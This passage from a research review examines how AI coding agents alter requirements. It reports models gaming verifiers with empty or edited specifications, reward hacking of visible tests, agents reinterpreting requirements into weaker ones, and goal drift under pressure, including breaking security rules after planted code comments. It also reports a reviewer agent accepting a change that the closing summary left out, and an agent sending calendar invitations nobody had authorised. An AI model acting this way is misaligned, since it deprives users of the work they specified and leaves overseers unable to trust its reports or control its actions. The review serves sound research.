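Wang and colleagues also had the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it looked at the code. This barely changed the number of faithful specifications across the three models, which rose from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of repair with feedback from the verifier raised the number to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the repairs than without them. Its share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round and then fell. When the code is wrong, a failed proof may be the right result,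 and a model that tries to repair the failure can bring the specification closer to the buggy behaviour.

### A check that an empty specification passes

Many systems for generating specifications count a result as a success when the verifier accepts it. This measure allows specification gaming, because a specification that requires nothing is the easiest to verify.

Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 Java specifications that a verifier had accepted. Language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written about 95% of them, and Houdini and another older tool had produced the rest. Of the total, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of these were just the original program with no specification. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% of the specifications both held on at least three-quarters of the valid runs and rejected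 at least three-quarters of the wrong outputs.

The paper's main example is a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The model's postcondition only requires a lowercase letter to become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass. The precondition also excludes characters such as "+", so the program doesn't have to handle them, although the real method does so correctly.

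Misu and colleagues also came close to testing for gaming by changing the score. They ran three coding agents with the verifier alone, then with an added tool that scored how well a specification accepted correct behaviour and rejected incorrect behaviour. With the tool, the share of specifications that met the 75% standard on tests the agents had never seen rose for all three agents on both sets of tasks. Codex gained the most, from 60% to 75% on one set and from 25% to 41% on the other, though three of the six gains were small enough to be due to chance.

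The agents were therefore able to write fuller specifications than they did with the verifier alone. That is consistent with gaming, but the tool also identified whether the precondition or the postcondition was at fault, so the agents may just have used the extra information. The fuller specifications were harder to verify. With the new tool, the share of Claude Code's specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74% on the first set, so a team tracking only that number would have concluded the tool made things worse.

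### Human-written specifications

People make these mistakes too, even when writing reference answers. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* audited 161 human-written Lean specifications that serve as reference answers for a benchmark called CLEVER, and found 80 of them faulty. Three AI agents carried out the audit, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

Most of the faults (48 of the 80) were mistakes in writing Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P then Q". For example, a program might be meant to return the largest item in a list. No program can satisfy "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest item" for every list, because the statement is always false for an empty list. The author would have meant "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest item". Someone reading the two statements in English might not notice the difference.

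Writing and proving a program exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For many of the others, the agents proved an implementation correct against the flawed specification, and they did so more often when the flaw had weakened the specification.

The agents did better than the human authors. The strongest, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, produced an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the problems over three rounds of attempts. The CLEVER problems are much easier than those in Verus-SpecGym, where the same model managed only 51%. The agents also judged the validity of their own CLEVER specifications, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. Claude's errors were mostly missing conditions rather than mistakes in notation, so a project that went back to human authors would probably replace these errors with a different kind.

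For another 13 problems, the English allowed more than one sensible reading, and Claude never matched the one in the reference. In its last round, Claude tried to list every admissible reading of the 105 problems it hadn't matched in the round before. This produced 290 candidate specifications, only 15 of which were equivalent to a reference. Meyer argued that formal notation makes people ask questions that prose lets them skip, but readers can't tell from the notation of a specification that expresses only one reading whether anyone asked those questions.

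### Reading the specification back without the requirement

A test can expose a weak contract by showing that the contract isn't strong enough to prove the expected result. In the Dafny language, the verifier checks a test using only the contract, not the program's code. If the contract for sorting requires only increasing order, the verifier can't prove that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, because an empty list would also satisfy the contract. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to check contracts for 110 programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced contracts and proofs that passed for 98.2% of them. The method works only if somebody has written good tests, which then stand in for the goal.

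One way to check a contract without tests is to show a model the requirement and the contract and ask whether they match. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.3-Codex on its own contracts, and it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Amster and colleagues suggest that seeing the requirement biases the judge. After reading that the program should sort a list, a model tends to see sorting in the contract even when the contract doesn't specify it.

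Their tool, claimcheck, separates the two tasks:

1. One model receives the formal text and describes in plain English what it guarantees. It never sees the requirement.
2. A second model compares this description with the requirement and decides whether they express the same guarantee. It never sees the formal text.

In one example, the requirement is to remove the front item of a list, but the contract has a wrong index and specifies removing the last item instead. The first model's description of the result, "all elements except the last one", makes the mistake obvious when compared with the requirement.

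To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text written in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. They made most of the unfaithful pairs by damaging the formal text of a faithful one. If every faithful text were an untouched original, a judge could score well by spotting signs of editing without working out what the text meant. So they added 1,029 control rewrites, which change the formal text but not its meaning, for example by adding "and true" or a double negation. For Dafny, they kept a control only if the verifier proved it equivalent to the original.

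The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful pairs it rejects. A judge that always gave the same answer would score 50.

| Method (Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge) | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call with both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call, plus a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
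| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because claimcheck's judge gets the same list. Claimcheck scores 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than that row. Also giving the judge the formal text lowers the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge then rejects more of the faithful pairs. Giving the first model the requirement reduced the share of unfaithful pairs that claimcheck caught by 6 to 9 points, which supports the idea that the requirement biases the description.

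Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. On Lean, it missed about 12% of the unfaithful pairs, compared with about 4% for the single call with the list. The single call would therefore have been the better choice on Lean for a team mainly worried about unnoticed changes of meaning. The Isabelle and Rocq results are weaker evidence about missed errors, because in most of their unfaithful pairs the specification states the opposite of the requirement, which is easy to catch.

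The gain also shrinks as the judge improves. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges, using the version in which the judge also sees the formal text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained up to 27 points over a plain single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 in a single call, and with claimcheck it came within a point of what the list alone achieved. They also cite an earlier study, Mathesis, in which translating Lean statements back into English did clearly worse than asking a judge directly. Models wrote the statements in that study, whereas the errors in claimcheck's benchmark were introduced deliberately. Back-translation may therefore be most useful with cheaper judges, and it needs testing on errors that models make themselves.

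### Whether this would work on English rewrites

Amster and colleagues tested only formal texts, but the same two steps could apply to an English rewrite. One model would describe what the rewrite requires without seeing the original, and a second would compare that description with the original. For the clinic's text-message version, the description might be that the system must send a text within 15 minutes of a cancellation, whether or not the patient has already left. The second model would have a good chance of detecting that this differs from what the manager asked for.

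Some of the benefit would probably disappear if the rewrite were in English instead of a formula. Putting a formula into English makes its meaning much easier to see, but rewording English may produce little more than a paraphrase. A formula also has only one meaning, while an English rewrite can be ambiguous, and the first model might settle on one reading without noticing, as human readers do. Asking it for concrete cases instead of a summary might help, since "a patient who leaves after ten minutes gets the message on the bus" is less ambiguous.

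A change in the English can also be harder to catch than a change in the formal text. In 62 of the Dafny pairs, only the requirement changed. For example, "Swap two integers" became "Assign the second integer to the first integer", while the contract still described a full swap. The plain single call missed about a quarter of these changes.

Amster and colleagues left out another 60 pairs, in which both the requirement and the contract had become weaker. Such pairs often match, so comparing them reveals no error. The same would happen if a rewriter weakened a requirement and another model then translated the new version faithfully. A team would have to compare the formal text with the stakeholder's original words to catch the change.

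Testing the method on English would also require control rewrites that preserve the original meaning. No prover can certify that two English sentences mean the same thing, so the people who wrote the requirements would have to confirm which rewrites were faithful, preferably before seeing the unfaithful ones. Without those controls, a judge that flagged every edited sentence would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless for checking edits.

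## Coding agents that write the specification they then implement

The researchers who tested formal contracts could compare them with the original problem statements, but a developer who works with a coding agent often has less to compare a specification with. In this form of the specification-driven development mentioned earlier, the developer types a short request, the agent expands it into a specification, a person may approve the text, and the same agent or another one builds the software from it.

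Breaux and Singhal distinguish three versions of specification-driven development. In spec-first development, the specification guides the first implementation, and the code may drift from it later. In spec-anchored development, the team maintains the specification alongside the code and uses tests to keep them aligned. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification, and a model generates the code from it. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) argues for treating the specification as the source in this way, after an agent generated from a 926-word specification implemented the same specification again from scratch.

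The more authority a specification has, the more damage a sentence that misstates the goal can do. When code and specification disagree, *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) advises the team to fix the code if the specification is valid, and to revise the specification if it was wrong or incomplete. To know which applies, the team needs some record of the goal outside the specification.

A prompt that asks an agent to write a specification can contain very little detail. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects and found 27 such prompts. Their median length was 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". Students added 14% of the specifications in the same commit (saved set of changes) as the code they describe, so the project history can't show that anyone read those specifications before the code was written. Delegating the draft is normal. In GitHub's Spec Kit, a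 popular tool for this, the agent drafts the specification and the developer reviews it.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. The practitioners reported that spec-driven development made agents more reliable but took more planning and review work.

The details an agent adds when it expands a request can be good or bad. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that invents a rule for silently dropping duplicate refund requests. In a specification, this rule would look just like a sensible detail the developer had forgotten to mention.

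### Turning a bug report into requirements

Bug reports usually need some expansion, since people write them to tell colleagues about a problem and not to instruct a programmer. Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *REAgent*, cite research in which more than 70% of reports lacked essentials such as steps to reproduce the fault. Their system works as follows:

1. An agent explores the code and turns the report into a structured requirement with nine headings, including expected behaviour, root cause and solution.
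2. A second agent writes a patch (a change to the code) from this requirement, along with ten test scripts.
3. The requirement's score is the share of the ten scripts that the patch passes. If the patch passes all of them, REAgent accepts it and stops.
4. Otherwise, a third agent looks for defects in the requirement. A conflict contradicts the original report, an omission leaves out something the report contains, and an ambiguity allows several readings.
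5. The first agent revises the requirement, and the process repeats for up to four rounds. If no patch has passed every script by then, REAgent bases the final patch on the highest-scoring requirement.

In one example, a report about the web framework Django concerned files ending in ".Z" but didn't name their encoding. An agent working directly from the report guessed that the encoding was "Z". REAgent's requirement included the correct file type, and the patch worked. Nobody had to ask the reporter for the missing value, because it was a fact about existing software.

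Kuang and colleagues took 100 issues from each of three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues with hidden tests. Trae-agent ranked first or tied for first among the five rival systems in every comparison.

| Issues resolved | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae-agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| REAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 21% |
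| Trae-agent with Qwen-Plus | 17% | 24% | 5% |
| REAgent with Qwen-Plus | 24% | 32% | 15% |

Most of the gain came from the repeated rounds. With DeepSeek and a single round, REAgent resolved 25.7% of the issues on average, about the same as Trae-agent's 24.7%. Four rounds raised this to 34.7%. Some of the improvement may come from having more attempts, since the researchers had switched off Trae-agent's module for using extra computation. But Agentless, another rival, resolved only 24% even with ten rounds. Running something built from a requirement was a better check than having a model read the requirement, since REAgent resolved 7.7 percentage points fewer issues on average when a model's reading replaced the tests.

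The third agent keeps the refinement tied to the original report by comparing the requirement with it to find conflicts and omissions, but it does this only after a test has failed. The tests come from the requirement's reproduction steps and success criteria, and REAgent revises the tests when the requirement changes. If the requirement contains a mistake that both the patch and the tests reproduce, the patch passes all ten test scripts and REAgent accepts it without going back to the report.

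This could easily happen in practice. Kuang and colleagues checked the generated scripts against the benchmarks' correct patches, and even after four rounds only 30–56% of the scripts were right. Hidden tests exposed the bad patches in the study, but a company would need the person who reported the bug, or a maintainer who knows what the software should do, to catch them. The researchers don't report how many of the failures came from a requirement that had changed the goal.

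### Six items that became thirty

Grabowski (2026), in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine*, describes a tool that keeps a specification for each component of a program and blocks progress when the code and the specifications disagree. The worked example is a game in which the computer picks a number from 1 to 100 and answers each guess with "higher", "lower" or "correct". A person typed a short goal, and a planner model proposed a longer one, which the person kept:

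| | Typed by the person | Proposed by the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 3 | 12 |
| Statements that must always hold | 2 | 10 |
| Exclusions | 1 | 8 |

An agent then built the game, which passed all 43 of its tests, and the engine's automatic checks found no errors. A reviewer model compared the result with the thirty-item goal and found three gaps. The goal ruled out storing data between runs and using the network, but no test would have caught either. The command-line specification also left out two things the goal required, a prompt for each guess and an error message with a particular exit code.

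One revision closed all three gaps. The second check found a new one, which was that no test showed the secret number varying from game to game. To fix this, the planner narrowed an earlier criterion so that identical runs had to give identical output only if the player had chosen the same seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable). The planner explained this in a note, and the person saved the change. The third check found no gaps, and by then the game had 47 passing tests.

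The checks were worthwhile because they found omissions that had gone undetected even though every test passed. Narrowing the criterion was legitimate because the person had an explanation of what would change before accepting it.

But every check compared the game with the thirty items, not the original six. If the planner had added an item the person didn't want, the reviewer would have reported a gap if the game lacked it and success if the game included it. The bans on stored data and network use reflect answers the person gave during set-up, but Grabowski doesn't say whether the error message and exit code came from the person or the planner. The planner, coder and reviewer also ran on the same model, which Grabowski acknowledges as a limitation.

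The engine is stricter about component specifications than about the goal. Rewording a promise that another component relies on counts as a breaking change, because the engine can't detect whether the meaning has changed. When a model shortened one specification from 55 lines to 50, the engine flagged the change and showed both versions side by side, and the person didn't save the new one. This will sometimes be annoying, but it prevents a change of meaning from being mistaken for a simple tidying of the wording. Grabowski's rules for breaking changes don't cover the goal document, so the 24 extra items needed only the person's agreement.

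Grabowski also gave the thirty-item goal to two more autonomous runs, which ended with 130 and 229 tests. In the second run, a reviewer model accepted a breaking change instead of the person, and the closing summary left this out. The decision was recorded in the engine's log, and the person learned of it from a later check. Grabowski has since fixed the summary.

### One migration, 193 lines or 1,597

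Specifications have no standard length. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026) gave several coding agents the same request for a tool that converts database scripts from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Amazon's Kiro wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines, and Google's Gemini wrote about 193.

The researchers then had agents build the tool from their own specification or another agent's. In some cases, the agent first rewrote the other agent's specification in the form it preferred. The researchers ran the finished tools on 1,802 Oracle scripts for which they had PostgreSQL versions.

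| Builder and specification | Valid SQL in the output | Structural similarity to the reference (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, its own | 45.5% | 0.69 |
| Gemini, Kiro's (first run) | 0% | 0.08 |
| Gemini, Kiro's (second run) | 2.3% | 0.015 |
| Gemini, Kiro's after rewriting | 43.6% | 0.22 |
| Copilot, its own | 43.5% | 0.26 |
| Copilot, Kiro's | 43.4% | 0.55 |
| Copilot, Kiro's after rewriting | 14.1% | 0.03 |

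Gemini failed almost completely until the specification was rewritten, and even then its output was much less similar to the reference than when it used its own specification. For GitHub's Copilot, rewriting made a usable specification much worse. Specification length didn't predict quality, since Kiro did better on almost every measure with Gemini's specification than with its own.

Grynets and colleagues suggest that Gemini struggled partly because of how Kiro's specification presented the information, and not only because information was missing. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because they report one rewriting result for each agent, and repeated runs can differ a lot. Gemini's two attempts with Kiro's original text scored 0.68 and 0.035 for word-level overlap with the reference scripts. None of the tools in the table worked well. At most 2.4% of the converted scripts ran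 without changes, though the researchers tested them on an empty database, which probably lowered that figure.

The scores also can't show whether a rewrite kept the goal, because the researchers scored only the converted scripts. Besides the scripts, the original request required a structured report on each conversion, notes on what needed fixing, and the preservation of anything the tool couldn't convert. A rewrite could drop the report without losing any marks. Copilot's rewrite may have lost requirements or only arranged them badly, and the way to find out is to compare it with the original request.

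### What a person approves

At ten seconds per line, reading Kiro's specification would take almost four and a half hours, and reading Gemini's would take about half an hour. Many people will presumably skim the longer one, and even a careful reader could miss what it leaves out. To judge the additions, the reader also needs to know which lines came from the original request.

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied nine of their own projects, in which Claude Code needed a person's approval before moving from one document to the next. Before each approval, a reviewer agent checked the document against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, the reviewer agent found a serious ("blocking") defect in 15 of 20 documents at the first review.

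The workflow then has the writing agent fix these defects and deliver the revised text without requesting another review, so the person may approve wording that the reviewer never saw. Some revised documents were reviewed again, and in six of these reviews the reviewer found a blocking defect after an earlier version had passed without one. The revision may have introduced these defects, or the reviewer may have missed them the first time.

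Abdo and Brom don't measure how closely anyone read what they approved. Some approvals don't involve a person at all. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that had begun to require someone other than the author to approve code changes. Of the 263 changes merged after that, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

People may judge the resulting code better if they write a specification than if they approve one. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote short Python programs with GPT-4o. Participants who didn't have to write a specification overestimated their code's score on hidden tests by about 23 percentage points. Those who first had to write out constraints, forbidden behaviour and edge cases underestimated their score by 22 points, and their code failed about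 half as many tests (11.4 of 33, compared with 21.5). A lighter template reduced failures by only 9%.

The fuller template made people work out details they would otherwise have left to the model. Someone who approves a generated list of edge cases may get the better code without becoming more cautious about it. Onagh and Nayebi didn't test this, but a group that only approved specifications would be easy to add.

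*SLR-Eval* (2026) tested AI reviewers by giving 23 coding agents real design proposals from projects such as Linux and Kubernetes and comparing the agents' criticisms and suggested revisions with those of the projects' expert reviewers. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. The agents did worst on scope, rationale and high-level design decisions, where they averaged 11.1% and where a changed goal would be most likely to show. The benchmark gives no credit for valid criticisms that the experts didn't make, so the agents may be better reviewers than these scores suggest.

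*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) cites a study of software modernisation in which self-review approved 31.7% of the cases where the meaning had drifted, without flagging the change. A second model may catch more, but Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who rely on the same documents add no new evidence about what the stakeholder wants. In the number game, even a hundred reviewers who saw only the thirty-item goal couldn't have found out which items the person cared about.

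### Tests an agent can see and tests it can't

Coding agents' work is usually checked with a set of tests, which could reward specification gaming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents' results on visible tests overstate their success on hidden tests of the same specification.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a small program that reads a data format (about 1,500 lines) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group results. The held-out tests combine features, for example by joining two tables and then grouping the result. They add no new requirements, because the specification already says that the features must work together. The gap is the difference between the two pass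 rates:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its features worked on their own, but the grouping code couldn't handle columns that came from a join.

The gap tends to grow with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds. The line rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21) because some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some long ones split easily into parts.

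Almost every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so those tests hardly distinguished strong models from weak ones. Weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests and so had larger gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest had some gap. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Given the trend, newer models may well do better.

When Zhao and colleagues gave agents more visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on a C compiler.

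Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming, but that label is too strong for most of it, since they inspected a sample of the programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A programmer who tried in good faith to build the whole database but found the combinations hard would leave the same kind of gap. Krentsel and colleagues would call this an "evaluation gap", meaning the tests didn't enforce something the requirements already stated.

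Some specification gaming is clearly optimisation towards the visible tests. In one run, the search procedure that selected among an agent's attempts chose a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones over a working compiler that passed 53% and 43%.

A gap can also appear when people supervise the work. Claude Opus 4.6 built a separate 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, using an established test suite that the compiler eventually passed in full. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most failures involved programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The established suite tested only whether correct programs ran correctly. Some of the formal contracts in the previous section had a similar fault.

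SpecBench gave agents a fixed specification and had them write only the program, so it does not show an agent rewriting a requirement to make a check easier to pass. To test for that, researchers would have to let the agent edit the requirement and vary whether it also had to build the result. REAgent's agents revise a requirement and the tests for it, but Kuang and colleagues didn't measure whether the requirements became easier to meet.

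*SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for tests that contradict a task's description, avoids this risk by design. The agent that writes its formal specification never sees those tests, so they can't influence the specification.

### Agents that talk themselves into a weaker requirement

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest evidence on agents that change a requirement for themselves. Wang and Zhang use "specification satisficing" to mean that an agent considers a design that meets a requirement, then chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The agent works from its own version of the requirement while the written one stays the same.

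They identify four types of reason. The examples below apply them to the clinic's requirement that patients hear of a cancellation before setting out.

| Type of reason | What an agent might conclude |
|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | "Hear of" can mean that the clinic has sent a message |
| Narrowed scope | Every patient has a mobile phone, so landlines don't matter |
| Lowered standard | Reaching most patients in time is good enough |
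| Perceived conflict | Another rule bans messages at night, so a late cancellation can wait until morning |

In one real task, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to write a function that repaired the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly. It first considered the correct approach, which was to apply new data only to the failed fields. But this would have lost an error message, so it chose a design that could overwrite the good fields. It described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and reinterpreted the phrase to fit the design. The program failed two of 69 tests.

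The agent had considered the correct design, so this wasn't a simple misreading. The choice doesn't prove that the agent was trying to make the work easier, though the agent later called it the "simplest implementation". The agent couldn't change the tests, and Wang and Zhang didn't vary whether it had to build the result itself.

Their remedy, SATISFIX, pauses the agent before it writes code. The agent is first told that the people who wrote the task may revise the description, and is asked where it has decided to handle a requirement differently and why. After it replies, it is told that the description will stay as it is, and it has to reconsider each choice against it. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, SATISFIX raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs.

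The wording of the first message seems to matter. The full SATISFIX method, which casts the agent as an adviser to the task's authors, had a success rate of 49.6%. When Wang and Zhang instead asked the agent directly about its departures, the rate was 43.4%, the same as without SATISFIX. When they asked it to check its plan for mistakes, the rate was 44.2%. The comparison needs repeating because each figure comes from a single run and the full method's gain over the unaided agent is about seven tasks.

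If this holds up, it suggests a better way to ask for approval. The agent could list the requirements it has decided to treat differently and give its reasons, which would be much shorter than a 1,597-line specification. A clinic manager could read "assumes every patient has a mobile phone" and object before anyone wrote the code.

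## Coding agents that depart from a written instruction during long tasks

The agents in Wang and Zhang's study settled for a weaker requirement before they wrote any code. An agent can also follow an instruction at first and depart from it much later, which researchers call goal drift. The written instruction stays the same, so comparing versions of the document can't reveal the drift, and the evidence has to come from what the agent does.

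### An investment fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made the first measurements by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instruction was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each quarter the model traded stocks and read news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors and staff. The news and emails all favoured the other goal, but none contained an instruction to change goals.

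The drift score measures how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that a model invested in stocks suited to the goal. A model that invested 80% this way without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2. If a model did better under pressure, the researchers recorded 0 instead of a negative number, so chance variation can only raise the average.

When the prompt only stated the goal, average drift scores were 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Models therefore drifted in both directions, but more strongly towards lower emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

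The shorter prompt may have been incomplete, and some of the behavior scored as drift may be a reasonable reading of it. Emails from investors are a normal source of information about what a fund's owners want, and a human manager who ignored them could be in trouble. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

### Rules that conflict with security or privacy

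Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, ran a similar experiment on software. Their agents worked in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. Each agent got a rule from a file called AGENTS.md, which OpenCode adds to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. The researchers tested three rules and their opposites:

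| Values in conflict | Rule favouring the first value | Rule favouring the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send user records without anonymising them | Anonymise all user records |
| Convenience and security | Write test-account passwords into the code | Keep those passwords out of the code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on the login check already made | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

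A run consisted of 12 programming jobs in random order. Each job required the agent to either follow the rule or break it, and a simple text search of the code showed which it did. In half of the experiments, the existing code contained comments arguing against the rule. One was a friendly tip that most teams had stopped rechecking logins because it was slow. Another was a "mandatory" notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy failure.

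GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each completed ten runs of every experiment. When the rule was to send raw records, GPT-5 mini followed it if there were no comments, but broke it almost every time if comments argued for privacy. Haiku also shifted strongly towards privacy. When the rule was to anonymise and the comments argued for raw data, both models almost always followed the rule.

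Both models also left out the required passwords more often as a run went on. GPT-5 mini at first relied on the earlier login check, as instructed, but by the ninth job it added the forbidden check in every run. A second model, which looked for signs of a deliberate choice, found the same rise from 0% to 100%, so the added checks weren't accidental. It found no such signs when GPT-5 mini and Grok left out passwords without any pressure, and those agents may just have lost track of the rule.

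Grok drifted in the opposite direction on privacy. Its only deliberate departures in that pair came when the rule required anonymising data and the comments asked for raw data. The direction of drift therefore depends on the model, so a team that changes models could find its agents departing from different rules.

Saebo and colleagues attribute the pattern to values the models hold more strongly. The comments may instead explain part of it, because it is hard to make the two sides equally persuasive. A threat of fines from auditors is a better reason to break a rule than an analyst's complaint about lost accuracy. The codebases were also small, and the researchers admit they had to contrive the rules to force a yes-or-no choice.

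The AGENTS.md files included reasons for their rules. In the file that required raw records, the reasons were that a data agreement authorised them and that later analysis needed them. Knowing the reason for a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, though the experiment had no version without reasons for comparison.

### Why a consistent direction matters

Random errors can partly cancel, while errors in one direction add up. According to one of the comments in the experiment, rechecking a login takes about 150 milliseconds. Suppose a payment passes through 16 functions and an agent makes a mistake in each, either adding a check that shouldn't be there or leaving out one that should. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the total delay will typically be off by about √16 × 150 = 600 milliseconds, in either direction. If the agent always adds a check, the payment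 takes 16 × 150 = 2,400 milliseconds longer. The typical random error grows with the square root of the number of mistakes, while the error from always adding a check grows in proportion to that number.

Only the delay cancels, however. A function without a necessary check is still insecure, no matter how many unnecessary checks the others have.

When reviewers know the direction in which an agent tends to depart from its instructions, they can first check the rules it is most likely to break, but attackers can use the same knowledge. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone able to add comments to a codebase could invent a security concern to steer an agent away from a legitimate instruction.

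The stakeholder might welcome some of these departures. Few companies want passwords in their source code, and a manager who wrote the raw-data rule before the auditors complained might be relieved that the agent followed the notice. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) includes a hospital simulation in which the instruction is to put insured patients first and the pressure is to treat the sickest first, and most doctors would prefer an agent that departed from that instruction.

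Even so, whoever owns the rule should decide, so they need to know about the departure. In a scheduling task from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), 19 of 40 runs included at least one step that nobody had authorised. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent calendar invitations because data returned by an earlier step contained a recommendation to send them. It told the user about the invitations in its final report, after they had gone out.

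### When a clearer prompt helps

Menon and colleagues returned to the investment fund with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 quarters when told to maximise profits. They then had each model take over a fund that had already drifted under GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, although they had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch. Coding agents often take over half-finished work, so this is a realistic risk.

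In this takeover test, the researchers compared two system prompts. The more explicit one added that the model had to use its entire budget, including the money in stocks the fund already held. GPT-5-mini didn't fully keep to the goal with the vaguer prompt but did so consistently with the explicit one. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. Unclear wording explains most of GPT-5-mini's drift but little of the other models' drift, so a team that tested only GPT-5-mini might wrongly conclude that rewriting the requirement more clearly would fix the problem in general.

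### Holding to a requirement the user has withdrawn

An agent that never departs from its first instruction will keep following it even after the user changes it. Menon and colleagues also tested for this by editing the system prompt after 15 quarters to change the goal from profit to lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Sonnet 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning turned on. Nobody told the models about the change, so some may not have noticed it.

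Users usually announce changes, but over several messages. Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent to text patients about cancellations, then tells it to phone them instead. The manager also asks it to leave out patients under 16, and later withdraws that exclusion. The current request is to phone every patient about cancellations, although the manager never put it in one sentence.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux from 125 tasks that already had a way of scoring answers, including programming problems, maths questions and database queries. For each task, they wrote conversations in which the user replaces some details and withdraws others. They kept a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade. The main measure is the proportion of tasks on which the model gets full marks for the final request. They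 compare this with the proportion when the model receives the final request in one message.

| Tasks with full marks | Final request given directly | Few changes | More changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |

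Opus 4.7 went from solving 74 tasks to solving 23. The other four models in the study had similar drops. The scores in the first column look low partly because 42 of the tasks ask for descriptions or summaries, where full marks are almost impossible to get. Gemini got full marks on none of these in either condition. On the other 83 tasks, Gemini solved 79 when it had the final request and 33 after the most changes.

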